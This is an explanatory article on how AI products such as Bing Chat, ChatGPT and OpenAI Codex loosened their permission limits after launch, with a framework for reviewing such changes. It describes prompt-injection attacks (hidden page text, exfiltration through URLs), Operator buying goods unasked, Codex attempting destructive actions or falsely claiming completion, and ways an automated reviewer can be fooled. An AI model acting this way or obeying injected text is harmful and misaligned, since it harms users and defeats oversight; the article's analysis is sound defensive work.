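# Permission creep in AI products after launch

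## What AI products are permitted to do, and how those limits change

A language model on its own produces text. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude wrap a model in ordinary software, which determines what effects the text can have. For example, the software may only display the code and emails that the model writes, or it may run the code and send the emails. Permission is what a product lets its model do, as distinct from capability, which is what the model is able to do.

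Companies often launch an AI product with tight permissions, such as blocking internet access or requiring the user's approval before every action. Later they loosen many of these limits, usually one release at a time. A relaxation is any change after launch that lets the AI do more, or do the same with less checking. The term doesn't imply that the company did anything wrong, since some limits are too tight at launch and make the product less useful.

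An accountant who is able to make a payment may still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to AI at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They first rate what a system can do, which sets an upper limit on its freedom, and then decide how much freedom within that limit carries an acceptable risk. If the risk is too high even under full human control, the system must be redesigned before anyone uses it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat independence from the user as a design decision, so a very capable system can still have to consult its user before each step. When a company releases a better model and loosens its limits on the same day, it is easy to miss that loosening the limits was a separate decision.

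### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone types, "Book me the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, and tell my sister when I arrive." A plain chatbot can only explain how to do this. To do it, the model needs tools, which are functions it can call to act outside the conversation, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the request, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to work from. An AI system that carries out a task over many steps in this way is called an agent.

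The agent opens ticket sites, which requires network access, and may then write a short program to compare fares. A cautiously designed product runs that program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the AI's actions from affecting other systems, so a mistake in the program cannot wipe the user's files. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet makes it safer still, but then the program cannot look up fares. Before paying, the product may show an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it happens. Whether the prompt appears can depend on a setting, which stays at its default for anyone who never opens the settings.

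Suppose one of the ticket sites includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads the page to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the AI reads to make it act against its user. It can work because the model receives both the user's request and the website's content as text, and Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data.

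Whether an agent can send a suspicious email depends on its permissions. An agent with no email tool cannot send it. An agent that must ask first will show the user the strange message and address, which helps if the user is still reading the prompts. People tend to pay less attention when they must answer many prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. An agent that may send email freely can send the message before the user notices.

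An AI agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a case involving Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. The user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, but it bought the goods. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before purchases and other irreversible actions, but training makes a behaviour likely without guaranteeing it. A payment page that stays locked until the user clicks would prevent such a purchase regardless of what the model writes.

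### Affordances and permissions

Researchers often make finer distinctions. Stix and colleagues use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and "permissions" for the authorisations to use its capabilities through them. In the train errand, the email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send from it is a permission. They give the example of a social media site, where an AI system can't post if it can open the site and read posts but lacks permission to publish, or if it has permission to publish but can't reach the site.

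*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies run internally, groups permissions by what they allow: reading what is there, creating new affordances, or using existing ones to act. The paper acknowledges that these categories are imprecise. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between agency and autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has considerable autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has a browser and a code editor but habitually asks before acting has more agency but little autonomy.

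A release can loosen limits by giving an agent a new tool or by reducing the checks on a tool it already has. Both leave the agent free to do something it could not do before, so it makes sense to count both as changes in permission when tracing a product's history.

### Six ways a limit loosens

Relaxations come in six kinds, and most releases that loosen anything fit at least one of them.

1. The company removes the limit. ChatGPT had no way to reach the web when it launched in November 2022, and now searches it unasked.
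2. The limit becomes optional. OpenAI's coding agent Codex started work in May 2025 with no internet access during its tasks, and within weeks users could switch access on.
3. The default flips. Web search in the command-line version of Codex began as something the user had to turn on and became something the user could turn off.
4. A numerical cap rises. Microsoft held its chatbot Bing Chat to five exchanges per conversation in February 2023 and allowed six a few days later.
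5. A machine replaces the human checker. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check decides in place of the user whether an action may go ahead.
6. The product reaches more users. OpenAI first gave ChatGPT's code-running tool to a small test group and in July 2023 opened it to all Plus subscribers.

One limit can go through several of these changes. A company might make a restriction optional in the spring, flip the default in the autumn and delete the setting the year after, describing each change in its release notes as a minor convenience. Flipping the default is probably the easiest change to underrate, because users still have the same choices, but it changes the result for people who don't make one.

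It is harder to see from outside when an automated reviewer has replaced a human checker. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on an automated reviewer that the user had little control over. Codex had an explicit switch for its automated reviewer, which was off by default and applied to every tool in a session or to none. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when a tool was set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. Users could rule this out only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner inferred the mechanism because they could not inspect the closed software, but their account suggests that a setting's label is weak evidence of whether a person or an automated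 reviewer is checking.

The sixth kind gives no single user's agent any new power, but a restricted audience is still a limit because it reduces how often mistakes happen. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 errands, a thousand users running one errand a day will encounter it about once every hundred days, while ten million users will encounter it about a hundred times a day.

### When relaxations become permission creep

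Permission creep is a series of relaxations that add up to a large change, with each step decided separately and nobody reviewing the total. Computer security has an older, related problem called "privilege creep", in which staff accounts accumulate access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes this to access being easier to grant than to take back, so an administrator who changes jobs twice may keep the access from all three jobs. The usual remedy is set out in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It includes the principle of least privilege, under which users and programs get only the access their tasks require, and a periodic review of whether the reason for each privilege still holds. If nobody can show that it does, the organisation takes corrective action.

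Permission creep has returned with AI agents. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick to set up. The agent's job later expands to fixing the problems it finds, which requires write access, and the team grants more access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft calls the process "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited".

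*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower version of permission creep, confined to a single task. Its simplest case has three steps: read a file, change a configuration, and send a message. The measure counts the permissions the agent holds but does not need at each step, then adds them up. The agent can finish the task under any of three arrangements. If it gets all three permissions at the start, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, it has zero, then one, then two, for a total of three. If each permission lapses after its step, the total is zero.

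Qwen2 7B, a small open model, was then tested on a simulated mail task. After the model sent the one email the task required, a delivery receipt arrived with a request to send a second email to an outsider. The second email went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still in force, and in none of the three where it had lapsed. The test covered only one model and one task, and its rule for ending permissions relied on advance knowledge of what every step would need, which no real product has. It shows the mechanism well enough but gives little indication of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

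In the cases Yu and colleagues studied, leftover permissions pile up within a single job. Permission creep in a product happens when the developer changes what every copy of the agent may do, but the accumulated permissions pose a similar danger because they interact. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that each permission in a chain can look innocuous while the combination creates a risk that a review of one permission at a time will miss. In the train errand, an agent that can read the user's email but not browse the web has few ways to leak it, and an agent that can browse the web but not read email has little to leak. If the agent can do both, a hostile web page can contain a request for the emails and a place to send them. Two teams could each have good reasons to approve one of these tools without either approving the combination.

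A planned staged rollout can involve the same releases in the same order as permission creep, but the developer treats the early limits as temporary from the start and lifts them as evidence arrives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the purpose of staged deployment as fixing problems and gaining confidence in a system's safety before releasing a more capable model to a wider audience. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises related work that favours offering AI through interfaces that let the developer monitor use and revoke access. Zheng and colleagues likewise want increases in freedom to be incremental and reversible.

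Permissions expand in both staged rollouts and permission creep, so expansion alone doesn't distinguish them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) starts from the premise that useful agents need authority that can change, and it would be odd to keep a product under its first-week restrictions forever. The two differ in how changes are reviewed. In a staged rollout, someone examines what happened after the last step, considers the new permission together with all the earlier ones, and can refuse it. In permission creep, each team checks only that its own change is reasonable, which it usually is.

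Legal scholars have studied the same problem in databases that drift from one use to another. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines that drift as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops adds that the term is pejorative, and that using it amounts to calling for a debate that people had skipped because the change was gradual. "Permission creep" is likewise a criticism of missing review, which does not determine the outcome, since unreviewed steps may still lead to a sensible result and carefully reviewed ones to an accident. Outsiders may also be unable to tell a company's rollout from creep if it reviews the combined effect of its changes in private and publishes nothing.

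### Five questions for each limit

Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing an AI system's affordances and permissions at set intervals and whenever its risks change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits in force at launch are incomplete evidence of the limits that will hold later. Judging what happened after launch requires answering five questions about each limit.

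- What was the limit, and why did the company set it? A stated reason gives outsiders something to test. If the reason was prompt injection, one can ask whether prompt injection had become less of a problem by the time the limit went.
- How long did the limit last? A few days leave little time to learn anything from use, though a long wait does not prove that anybody was learning.
- Who could lift it? It may have been the user, through a setting, or an employer's administrator, or only the developer. In some industries an outside regulator has to agree.
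- What evidence did the company publish when it lifted the limit? The natural place is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A test of the new tool alone is worth less than a test of the product with all its tools switched on.
- Did the company ever restore the limit? Going back is hard even inside a single agent: *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change or letting them expire. A company that has tightened a limit after trouble has at least shown that its releases can run in both directions.

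## Bing Chat's conversation cap and ChatGPT's first web and code tools

Microsoft and OpenAI each restricted a popular chatbot in 2023, a few months apart. Microsoft launched Bing Chat with no cap on conversation length, imposed a strict one ten days later and then raised it in steps. OpenAI added a web browser to ChatGPT, withdrew it within two months and brought it back that autumn.

### Ten days without a cap

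Bing Chat was a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Microsoft opened a limited preview with a waitlist on February 7, 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* At first, users could chat for as long as they liked, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reports that journalists and researchers soon got the chatbot to turn "emotional" or reveal internal information. Users also reported that it could not answer basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong, according to Fortune (2023).

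On February 15 Microsoft described the problem in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and that it tended to copy the user's tone. The company expected most users never to see this, since it took a lot of prompting.

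Both explanations fit how the chatbot worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the software sent the model each new message from the user along with the recent conversation, search results and a set of standing instructions. A long, heated exchange therefore became part of the input for the next reply. Clearing the conversation removed the exchange but kept the instructions.

Microsoft capped Bing chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day on February 17, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the chatbot's memory of the old one.

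Microsoft supported the five-turn cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they don't show whether five turns was safe. Five was well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The daily cap is harder to explain, because clearing the conversation already dealt with a confused model and Microsoft gave no separate reason for it.

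### From five turns to thirty

The five-turn cap lasted four days. Microsoft then raised one or both caps eight times by the start of June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Bing team, blog |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Bing team, blog |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin, Twitter |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin, Twitter |
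| March 7 | 8 | 120 | Mikhail Parakhin, Twitter |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi, Twitter |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Yusuf Mehdi, Twitter |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 | Michael Schechter, Twitter |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Jordi Ribas, Twitter |

Both caps rose sixfold in 104 days, increasing every 13 days on average. Most of the rise came early. The limit per conversation doubled in 19 days and quadrupled within 42 days, then stayed at 20 for two months.

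The public learned of most of the steps from executives' remarks. Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, announced the limit of 100 turns a day with "Enjoy!" (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). Microsoft raised the limit to eight turns per session without a press release or blog post, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Parakhin revealed that the daily limit had risen to 120 while apologising for a bug that had briefly cut conversations back to six turns (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*).

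Even people who followed the changes closely could miss one. Microsoft's release notes, reproduced in Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, describe the March increase as a jump from 6 turns to 10, omitting the days when the cap was 8. When Ribas announced 30 turns in June, Neowin's *Bing chat turn limits* called it the first expansion since mid-March, overlooking the increase to 20.

### The reasons and the missing test results

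Microsoft explained its increases to Bing Chat's turn limit less fully as the limit rose. It explained the first at some length in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, which My TechDecisions dates to February 21. Users had asked for longer chats, and Microsoft intended to bring them back "responsibly", starting with one extra turn. On March 8 Mehdi, a corporate vice president, wrote that engineers were "making steady progress with quality of experience", which gave the company confidence to expand the testing, as quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). Schechter mentioned that Microsoft had tested the increase to 20, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). By June, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* listed the increase to 30 alongside image creation and travel results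 and gave no safety reason for it.

Microsoft published no test results with these announcements. In April 2023, it described its testing methods in the same document that explains how the chatbot works. Staff wrote templates for conversations likely to go wrong, and a second AI system played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the resulting chats for harmful content, using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft wrote that it updated these measurements each time the product changed, but it gave no scores. The harms it named as examples were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), harmful content and claims the search results did not support. The document mentions "conversational drift", Microsoft's term for what happened in long chats, only as the reason for the turn limit.

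The missing scores matter most for the mid-March increase. About four weeks after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised it to 15 turns per conversation, the length at which the company had reported trouble, and by the end of the month it allowed 20. The model may well have handled long chats better by then, since Microsoft was changing the product daily. Comparing 20-turn conversations from February and late March would have shown whether it did, but Microsoft released no such comparison.

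Sources also disagree about whether Microsoft should have expected the trouble. The company wrote on February 21 that internal testing would not typically uncover long and intricate chats, and that this was why it held a public preview. The technology site Thurrott, in *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*, called that disingenuous because employees had voiced concerns about the chatbot in November 2022. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the software developer Simon Willison, links to a forum post from the same month in which a user in India described a secret preview of the chatbot misbehaving. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have received warnings about the chatbot's behavior without any tester having talked to it for two hours. But the warnings weaken the claim that only a public release could have exposed the problem.

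### What else changed while the cap rose

Besides the conversation cap, Microsoft loosened other limits on Bing Chat in the same months. In early March, when conversations still stopped at six turns, it introduced a "Creative" setting for longer and more descriptive replies. It also changed chat behaviours that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) notes that in May Microsoft opened the preview to everyone and dropped the requirement for a Microsoft account. Only weeks earlier, Microsoft had listed that requirement among its safeguards against abuse. People who did not sign in still got only a limited version.

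So by June a larger audience could hold longer conversations with a more expressive chatbot. These changes interact, because one suspected cause of the February trouble was that the model picked up the user's tone, and a chattier setting lets it do so more freely. Microsoft may have reviewed the changes together, but its announcements list them separately.

Demand pushed in the same direction, because some of the behaviour that had prompted the cap was also part of the product's appeal. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that many users missed the eccentric early version, and Microsoft had described people's use of the chatbot for "social entertainment" as a sign that the technology was finding a market.

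### How the cap ended

In September 2023 Parakhin wrote that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit was now "more of a bot throttling mechanism", a way to slow down automated traffic, and a reminder to start a new topic (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). Five months later, Microsoft (2024) still listed the turn limit as a safeguard against conversational drift. Evidently, the people who run a limit can come to think it no longer serves its original purpose while the published explanation stays the same.

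Microsoft dropped the daily cap of 300 for the free version of Bing Chat, by then renamed Copilot, in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April 2024, Microsoft removed the daily and per-conversation limits for business customers, in an announcement about access to a newer model and larger file uploads. The November 2026 description of Copilot's safeguards for individuals, Microsoft (2026), includes no turn limit. Copilot may instead remind people to take a break after a long continuous conversation, but the user decides whether to stop.

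Microsoft wrote on the day it set the cap that it would explore raising it, so the increases were not planned in secret. It raised the cap in small steps with users' reports in between, as in a staged rollout. But the public record contains no condition that had to be met before each increase, so outsiders could see the cap rise but could not predict when it should stop.

### ChatGPT's browser and its withdrawal

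When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not open web pages or run programs. Its training data ended in 2021, so it was of little use for recent events. In May 2023, OpenAI gave subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, a test feature called Browse with Bing, which let the model search the web and read pages. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023) describes the launch and reports that in late June users noticed the feature let them bypass publishers' paywalls.

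OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing tool on July 3. On its help page, quoted in CMSWire (2023), the company explained that a user who asked for the full text of a web page might get it, and that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" to "do right by content owners". In a post the next day, reproduced by Digital Trends (2023), OpenAI thanked subscribers for their help and wrote that it had started with a beta to make such discoveries.

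OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing the tool therefore concerned publishers' rights rather than users' safety. A browser also exposes a model to prompt injection, a term Willison had coined the previous September, but OpenAI did not cite that risk.

Browsing returned for Plus and business subscribers on September 27, 2023, after 86 days. OpenAI announced that the browser would obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and would identify itself so that sites could recognise it. Any publisher could check whether ChatGPT obeyed the file by editing it and watching what ChatGPT did. But publishers now had to block the browser themselves, because a site that took no action remained open to it.

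### What ChatGPT's code could reach

OpenAI had meanwhile been testing Code Interpreter, a tool that let ChatGPT write Python programs and run them in a sandbox. The sandbox had no network access, so a program could not contact a website or download packages, the bundles of ready-made code that most programs depend on. Some early testers found a way around the second restriction. Willison's *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* describes how a user could download a package on their own computer and upload it to ChatGPT, which would install it for the rest of the chat. Because the user did the downloading, they also decided what entered the sandbox.

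OpenAI opened the tool to all Plus subscribers in July 2023, the same month it withdrew the browser. The two decisions are consistent in terms of permissions, because the tool ran in a sealed sandbox and could not fetch a publisher's article. OpenAI later set separate network rules for its coding agent Codex and for ChatGPT agent, while code run in ordinary chats still had no network access.

Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that by January 2026 ChatGPT could install packages through an intermediary server run by OpenAI and use a separate tool to download files from the web into its sandbox. It could also run commands directly and write programs in ten more languages. All of this worked in a free account. Willison (2026) confirms in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that programs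 in the sandbox still could not contact the internet themselves.

One risk of the download tool is that a hostile web page might tell ChatGPT to download a file from an address that ends with the text of the user's private documents. The request itself would deliver the documents to the attacker's server, even if there were no file to download. Willison tried to build such an address, and the tool rejected it with an error stating that the address had not appeared in the conversation before. This restriction kept the model from making up an address that contained private text. ChatGPT's separate browsing tool accepted a short made-up address, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages. Willison thought the design was probably safe but wondered whether it would withstand a determined professional attacker. These were one developer's experiments over a short period, and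 Willison could find no test of the design published by OpenAI.

Willison found no official documentation of the new abilities and complained that OpenAI's release notes were out of date. The change can only be dated to "some point in the past few months" before January 26, 2026, and there is no stated reason for it to compare with the evidence. Anyone tracing permissions through release notes can therefore miss a substantial relaxation, even in one of the world's most widely used AI products.

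The latest account of the sandbox, from late August 2026, is again Willison's, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). In ordinary chats, the sandbox still blocked outgoing connections and apparently no longer installed packages. The package change would be a new restriction, but Willison was not sure of it, and the summary gives no reason for it.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which carries out whole tasks for subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Its cloud sandbox can copy code from public repositories, install packages and exchange data with outside services, and by default it appears to allow access to every website. Anthropic's comparable tool in Claude could reach only a short list of approved sites. Work also combines three things that Willison regards as dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content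 from strangers and a way to send information out. OpenAI had not explained how it protected Work against prompt injection. Willison expected it to use an automated reviewer like the one in Codex but had no confirmation. He also had to ask Work itself for a list of its tools, which came to 223.

In August 2026, code that ChatGPT ran in an ordinary chat could reach almost nothing, much as in 2023, while code it ran in Work could reach nearly the whole internet. The original sandbox's limit had mostly held, but paying customers could get past it by switching to Work in the same app.

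### Two reversals compared

People outside the companies exposed both of the problems that led to reversals in 2023. Journalists, researchers and curious users kept Bing Chat conversations going for far longer than Microsoft expected, and ChatGPT subscribers discovered that the browser could get them articles they had not paid for. Both companies then presented these discoveries as proof that their public tests were working. That claim has some merit, since each product was still in a preview or beta with a restricted audience and each company acted quickly. Microsoft imposed its cap ten days after launch and two days after describing the problem, and OpenAI withdrew browsing about a week after users noticed the loophole.

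A restriction's duration alone is a poor measure of how seriously a company tightened a limit. OpenAI's restriction was total and lasted twelve weeks. Microsoft's lasted in some form for more than a year, but its original five-turn cap lasted only four days. Within six weeks the cap was 20 turns, above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had reported that problems could begin.

The form of the restriction probably mattered. A cap is easy to raise by one or two, and no single increase seems to need much justification. A browser is either on or off, so OpenAI had to make one visible decision to restore it, and it had named a fault it meant to fix first. Outsiders could therefore judge the browser's return more easily than any of Microsoft's eight increases, though neither company published test results. OpenAI later opened the code sandbox to downloads without any announcement that Willison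 could find, so its openness in 2023 owed more to the circumstances than to a settled practice. In July 2023 it had to answer a grievance from publishers, whereas few people outside the company would have noticed that a sandbox had begun to install packages.

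## OpenAI Codex and access to the internet

A developer gives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a task such as fixing a bug, and it edits files, runs commands and returns the changed code for review. OpenAI launched the cloud version on May 16, 2025, without internet access while it worked on tasks. On June 3, OpenAI began letting users turn access on. Unlike the undocumented changes to ChatGPT's code sandbox, this change came with a public warning about its risks, and OpenAI had already explained the purpose of the original restriction in some detail.

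### What the offline container prevented

Each task ran in a container, a sandbox on OpenAI's servers that held a copy of the user's code. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the container had internet access during setup, when it copied the project and installed the packages the project needed. OpenAI then cut the connection and handed control to the model.

OpenAI listed four risks specific to Codex and counted its lack of internet access as a safeguard against three of them. If a user asked for help with a cyberattack, an agent in an offline container could not flood a website with traffic or break into a live system. A careless command could not wipe a remote database. The restriction also helped against prompt injection, because Codex could not read a malicious web page, and if it found malicious instructions in the project's own files, it could not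 send the code to anyone. The fourth risk, that Codex would falsely claim to have finished a task, was unrelated to internet access.

OpenAI also trained the model to ignore injected instructions, which it did in 98% of tests. OpenAI's example attacks tried to make Codex abandon its task or print "HACKED!" at a later step. The 2% failure rate matters more once the agent is online, because a successful attack can then send data out, and a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

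### The switch of June 3, 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change in a short post, writing that internet access was off by default, that there were "complex tradeoffs", and that people should "read about the risks carefully and use when it makes sense", as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Codex agent internet access*. The setting was for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, with Enterprise customers to follow, according to *Codex Updates*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. OpenAI opened Codex to Plus subscribers on the same day.

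Users turn on internet access separately for each environment, which is the saved configuration for a project. They can start with an empty list of allowed websites and add to it, choose a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow the whole internet. They can also restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information, blocking POST and the other types that send or change it.

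OpenAI's *Agent internet access* names four dangers: prompt injection, theft of code or secrets such as passwords, malware, and code whose licence restricts its use. In its example of an attack, a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug. Codex runs the script, which sends information about the project's latest change to a stranger's server. Either restriction would stop this attack, since the script makes a POST request to a site that is not on the preset list.

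Willison found the approach sensible but counted 71 domains on the preset list, any of which might offer a way to leak data. The list includes GitHub, where anyone can publish text, so an agent confined to the list can still read a stranger's instructions. Blocking POST requests does not prevent every leak either, because a GET request can carry private text in its URL. Willison later tried this method on ChatGPT's download tool.

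### What happened to the safety documents

OpenAI added a note to its launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), announcing the change and directing readers to the changelog and documentation. The note mentions no new safety tests. Further down, the post still states that Codex cannot reach external websites.

The launch system card still had its May 2025 wording in February 2026. In June 2026, a year after Codex gained internet access, OpenAI's (2025) web page for the card still described containers with no internet access and did not mention the change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* (2025), however, states that OpenAI updated its safety evaluations when it added internet access. The article then lists the dangers named in the user documentation, so this statement may refer to that document. OpenAI may also have reviewed the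 change internally, whether or not its policy required a review, but there is no sign that it revised the card or published new test results in June 2025.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) is the earliest system card known to cover the setting. It is dated September 15, 104 days after the setting appeared. OpenAI wrote that it had started with a strict limit to reduce risks "while we gathered early feedback", and that users had replied that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. A user might, for example, want internet access after forgetting to list a package that Codex needed.

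That is a fair reason to offer a choice, and forgotten packages are a common nuisance. But it is only evidence of demand. OpenAI published no figures on how well Codex resisted hostile websites when it was online. The September card reports the same 98% score on prompt injection as the May card and gives the same two examples of attacks, neither of which involves sending data out. Users' confidence is also a weak substitute for a test, because a leak can harm an employer or customers who had no say in the setting.

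OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), from December, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from February, repeat the explanation almost word for word. The description of the default settings did change. In September OpenAI said they were designed to be "as safe and secure as possible", but by December it said only that they provided "a robust baseline".

The model had changed much more than the internet setting, and a more capable model can make even an unchanged permission more dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, because the company could not rule out that it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI added other safeguards for this risk. But in May 2025 it had cited the offline container as a barrier to live hacking, and the February account of network access does not discuss what a model better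 at hacking might do with internet access turned on.

### The switch disappears and returns

In late June 2025, the internet access control disappeared from users' settings. In *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber reported seeing the control on June 24 and later finding it missing from both old and new environments. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan had lost it too. Some people found their older projects could still go online, while others reported that theirs had also stopped working.

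The users guessed that the cause was a bug, a plan to reserve the feature for Pro subscribers, or a future plan costing $2,000 a month. Several asked OpenAI for a statement. On the second page of the thread, people reported that the control was back, and one thanked OpenAI for the quick fix. OpenAI did not explain the cause in the thread, and no public explanation from the company is known.

The complaints show that people quickly came to rely on the new permission. Three weeks after it appeared, one user described "loads" of broken workflows and another called Codex "pretty useless" without it. OpenAI could have launched without internet access and disappointed few people, but removing it in July would have been much harder.

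Another complaint, from October 2025, concerned the most permissive setting. *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist* reports that Codex could reach common package sites but got an error from every other address. The user had set the access through an environment variable, which may not be the control that OpenAI documents, so the post does not establish that "unrestricted" access had a hidden limit.

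### Codex on the user's own computer

A month before the cloud agent, OpenAI had released a command-line version of Codex that runs on the user's own machine. It began with three modes, which *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) translates into today's settings. In "suggest" mode, Codex needed permission to do anything except read files. In "auto-edit" mode, it could also change files in the project without asking, and in "full-auto" mode, it worked inside the sandbox without asking.

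OpenAI later split these modes into two controls. The sandbox mode determines which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By August 2025 the default combination was called Auto, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025). Auto let Codex read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but Codex needed approval to work outside the folder or go online.

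Running Codex locally exposes more than running it in the cloud container. In the launch card, OpenAI warned that an agent on a user's computer could accidentally destroy data there. The February 2026 card shows that this concern was reasonable. OpenAI had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave such edits alone. The default mode also lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine, according to OpenAI's description of the Windows sandbox, so keeping documents private depends largely on blocking network access.

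Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Its command-line option is called "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", or "yolo" for short. Users choose it despite the warning in the longer name, and OpenAI later used this to argue for a third arrangement.

### Auto-review

On April 23, OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review, in which a separate agent checks riskier steps before they run. The sandbox stays in place, but Codex's requests to act outside it go to the reviewing agent instead of the user, much as in Claude Code's auto mode.

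Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make the case for it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They found that frequent prompts drove users to Full Access or to overly broad exceptions. A sizable minority of their colleagues had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One had given standing approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

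Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI used to illustrate the effect, Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, where nobody reviews them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the reviewer catches what a careful person would. In tests on invented cases, it refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and tampering, though they considered most of the missed cases too minor to block. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of actions in which Codex overstepped without any attacker, such as deleting something irreversibly. People trying to fool the reviewer sometimes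 succeeded. It also cannot see what happens inside the sandbox, and a deceptive model could write a request that looks harmless.

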